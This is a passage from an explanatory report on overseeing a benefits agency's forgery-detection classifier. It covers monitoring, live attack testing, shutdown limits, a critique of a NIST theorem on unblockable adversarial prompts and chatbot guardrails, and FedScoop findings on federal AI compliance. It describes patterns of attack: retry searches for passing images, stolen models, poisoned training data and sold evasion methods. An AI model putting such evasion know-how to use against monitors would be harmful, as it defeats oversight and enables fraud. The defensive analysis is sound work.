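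A case can also become a formality if the agency chooses the limits after seeing the results, copies the supplier's text, or attaches conditions that nobody has to carry out. A simple check is whether the agency wrote down, before testing, which result would make the official refuse. The official should name a person and a date for each condition. If nobody is assigned the records check, foreign documents could remain on the slower process indefinitely.

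### Monitoring after launch

For each submission, the agency should log the score, the threshold, the model's hash, the type of document, the number of retries and any linked accounts. It should also record the caseworker's decision, the waiting time and the result of any appeal. Because these records would help a forger and expose claimants, the agency needs to restrict access and set a date for deleting them.

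Several patterns could suggest an attack, but most also have innocent explanations.

| Sign | Possible attack | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Scores fall steadily over a series of retries | A forger is searching for an image that passes | A claimant is taking clearer photographs |
| Many scores lie just below the threshold | Forgers have a copy of the model | The scores have shifted after a software update |
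| Many accounts share a device or bank account | One person is filing claims in other people's names | A charity or relative is helping several claimants |
| False alarms jump for one country's documents | A saboteur has poisoned the training data | The country has issued a new card |
| The same edit appears in many caught forgeries | Someone is selling a working method | A popular phone app applies the edit automatically |

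Such changes are harder to detect in small groups. Suppose 100 people with genuine foreign documents submit claims each week and the classifier normally flags four. If the agency investigates whenever ten or more are flagged, chance alone will trigger an investigation about once every three years. If the true flag rate rises to 10%, there is about a 55% chance of an investigation each week, so the agency would usually notice within two or three weeks.

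Monitoring flagged documents gives no information about the forgeries that pass, so the agency also needs to test the live system. Each month it could send 100 forgeries reserved for testing, with new alterations, through the ordinary portal and block any resulting payments. The measured detection rate would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, small enough to detect a fall from 80% to 60%. The agency must keep these images out of the training data. Trained examiners should also recheck a random sample of the documents that passed.

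#### What appeals reveal

Appeals show only the errors that claimants contest. If the original classifier wrongly flags 60 foreign claimants and one in ten appeals, the agency sees only six of those errors. It should therefore count every flag that a caseworker overturns, whether or not the claimant appeals. If several appeals about one type of document succeed, the agency should check for both a fault and a poisoning attack.

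Complaints can reveal successful forgeries. For example, a person may apply for benefits and learn that somebody is already claiming in their name. The agency should trace that complaint to the document the system accepted, and include that document in the next attack test. If staff treat the complaint only as a dispute about one person's identity, the agency loses some of its best evidence that the system missed an attack.

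#### When to retest and when to stop

The agency should retest the system after a change to the model, threshold, portal or image processing, and after a newly published attack, an alert for one group or the theft of the model's files. It should also set a deadline for the next retest, so that the system does not go years without one if none of these events occurs.

The decision to switch off the system should depend on limits agreed before launch. For example, the agency could stop automatic approval if the false alarm rate for a group exceeds 5% for a month, if live tests show a detection rate below the minimum, or if someone publishes a working method of evading the system. One named official should be able to switch it off without the supplier's consent.

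The agency also needs a fallback it can run. Caseworkers who normally see several hundred flagged documents in every 10,000 claims could not suddenly examine all 10,000. The agency might instead return to an earlier version of the system, stop accepting retries or hold only large first payments. It should practise switching to the fallback, because an official who expects the switch to stop all payments will be reluctant to make it.

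### What NIST's theorem proves

The theorem that NIST announced in June is a mathematical argument for this kind of continuing work. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) considers a chatbot that accepts text prompts and a policy that forbids infinitely many of them. He assumes unlimited prompt length and computing power. A checker accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the checker can verify.

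The argument adapts a version of Gödel's theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

1. Choose a number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits".
2. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, but there are infinitely many forbidden prompts. The statement must therefore be true of some of them.
3. Suppose the checker could verify a proof of the statement for one such prompt. A program could then try all forbidden prompts and all proofs in order of length, and output the first prompt for which the proof worked.
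4. That program needs only some fixed instructions and the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to write. For a large enough *n*, the program is shorter than *n* bits, yet it outputs a prompt that no program so short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement.

If *n* is a million, for example, writing it takes about 20 bits. With 10,000 bits of fixed instructions, the program would be about 10,020 bits long, far less than a million bits.

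Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy, and NIST describes the result in the same way. The proof does not establish this conclusion. The statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, not about whether the policy forbids the prompt. Suppose a policy forbids every prompt containing the word "passport". It forbids infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies, but a simple word search would block them all.

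*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) considers a guard that checks a language model's outputs, assuming the model could produce any text. Under that assumption, a perfect guard exists if and only if some algorithm can always decide whether a text breaks the policy. Such an algorithm exists for a policy that bans specific phrases. None exists for an idealised policy based on whether a text is true, or on what it would do if run as a program, so every guard for such a policy makes infinitely many errors.

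Amer and colleagues stress that their result sets no minimum average error rate. Infinitely many errors can still be a tiny share of all cases. They advise policymakers to state the error rate they will tolerate and the use and attacker they expect, much as the benefits agency does in its requirements. They also show that a monitor can sometimes enforce a rule about actions without error. For instance, a payment system could refuse any second payment to the same bank account, even though no classifier can recognise every forgery.

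Vassilev also gives a version of the theorem for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. The number of possible prompts is then finite, but far too large to test them all. His proof allows that the statement about program length may be false for every forbidden prompt. In that case the theorem holds simply because the checker does not accept a false statement.

The theorem has little bearing on the forgery classifier, which examines images and has no forbidden information for a prompt to extract. The classifier makes errors because a good enough forgery can produce the same image as a genuine card, and no image classifier can then tell the two apart.

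NIST's practical advice is still sound: search constantly for new attacks, update continuously, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make new attacks too expensive for attackers to find. For the benefits agency, the better argument for this advice comes from experiments, in which researchers have repeatedly broken defences that passed their first tests. The California wig case also showed that forgers can reuse a method that works, so making one forgery unprofitable would not be enough.

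### How US agencies met the April 2026 deadline

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the 3 April deadline for M-25-21's minimum practices, and examined the inventories they had published soon afterwards.

The Department of Veterans Affairs had the most to report, and filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses. It moved four other uses back to an earlier stage or retired them, so the requirements no longer applied. The Department of Labor said it had complied and had paused or stopped any use that did not meet the requirements. Its inventory listed only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information.

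Other entries had gaps. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the agency was still developing monitoring procedures and had not completed an independent review. The State Department gave no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. The Environmental Protection Agency had not met all the requirements for its one deployed use.

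Some agencies reduced their obligations by reclassifying systems as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this with a records system, and the Department of Energy did it with two Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory. These decisions may be correct, since an office assistant need not be the principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. But readers can't tell from the inventory alone whether an agency was correcting a mistake or avoiding the rules.

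The Department of Energy also recorded a waiver of independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos, although it had classified the tool as not high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology told FedScoop that waivers could become more common and that they would indicate how well agencies were managing risk.

Five departments had neither published an updated inventory nor replied to FedScoop: Transportation, Commerce (NIST's parent department), Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security. Homeland Security, which uses a face-matching app in law enforcement operations, had been partly shut down for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said the shutdown did not excuse missing a legal deadline the department had known about.

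These findings describe the weeks around the deadline, and agencies may have filled the gaps since. They also cover only what agencies recorded. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed 810 fields, but none of the minimum practices explicitly includes attack testing, so it could have filled in every field without attacking any model. Similarly, NASA's missing review doesn't prove that its system is weak. To learn whether an agency's system is robust, an auditor would need the attack budget, the results by group and the name of someone outside the development team who had repeated the attack.
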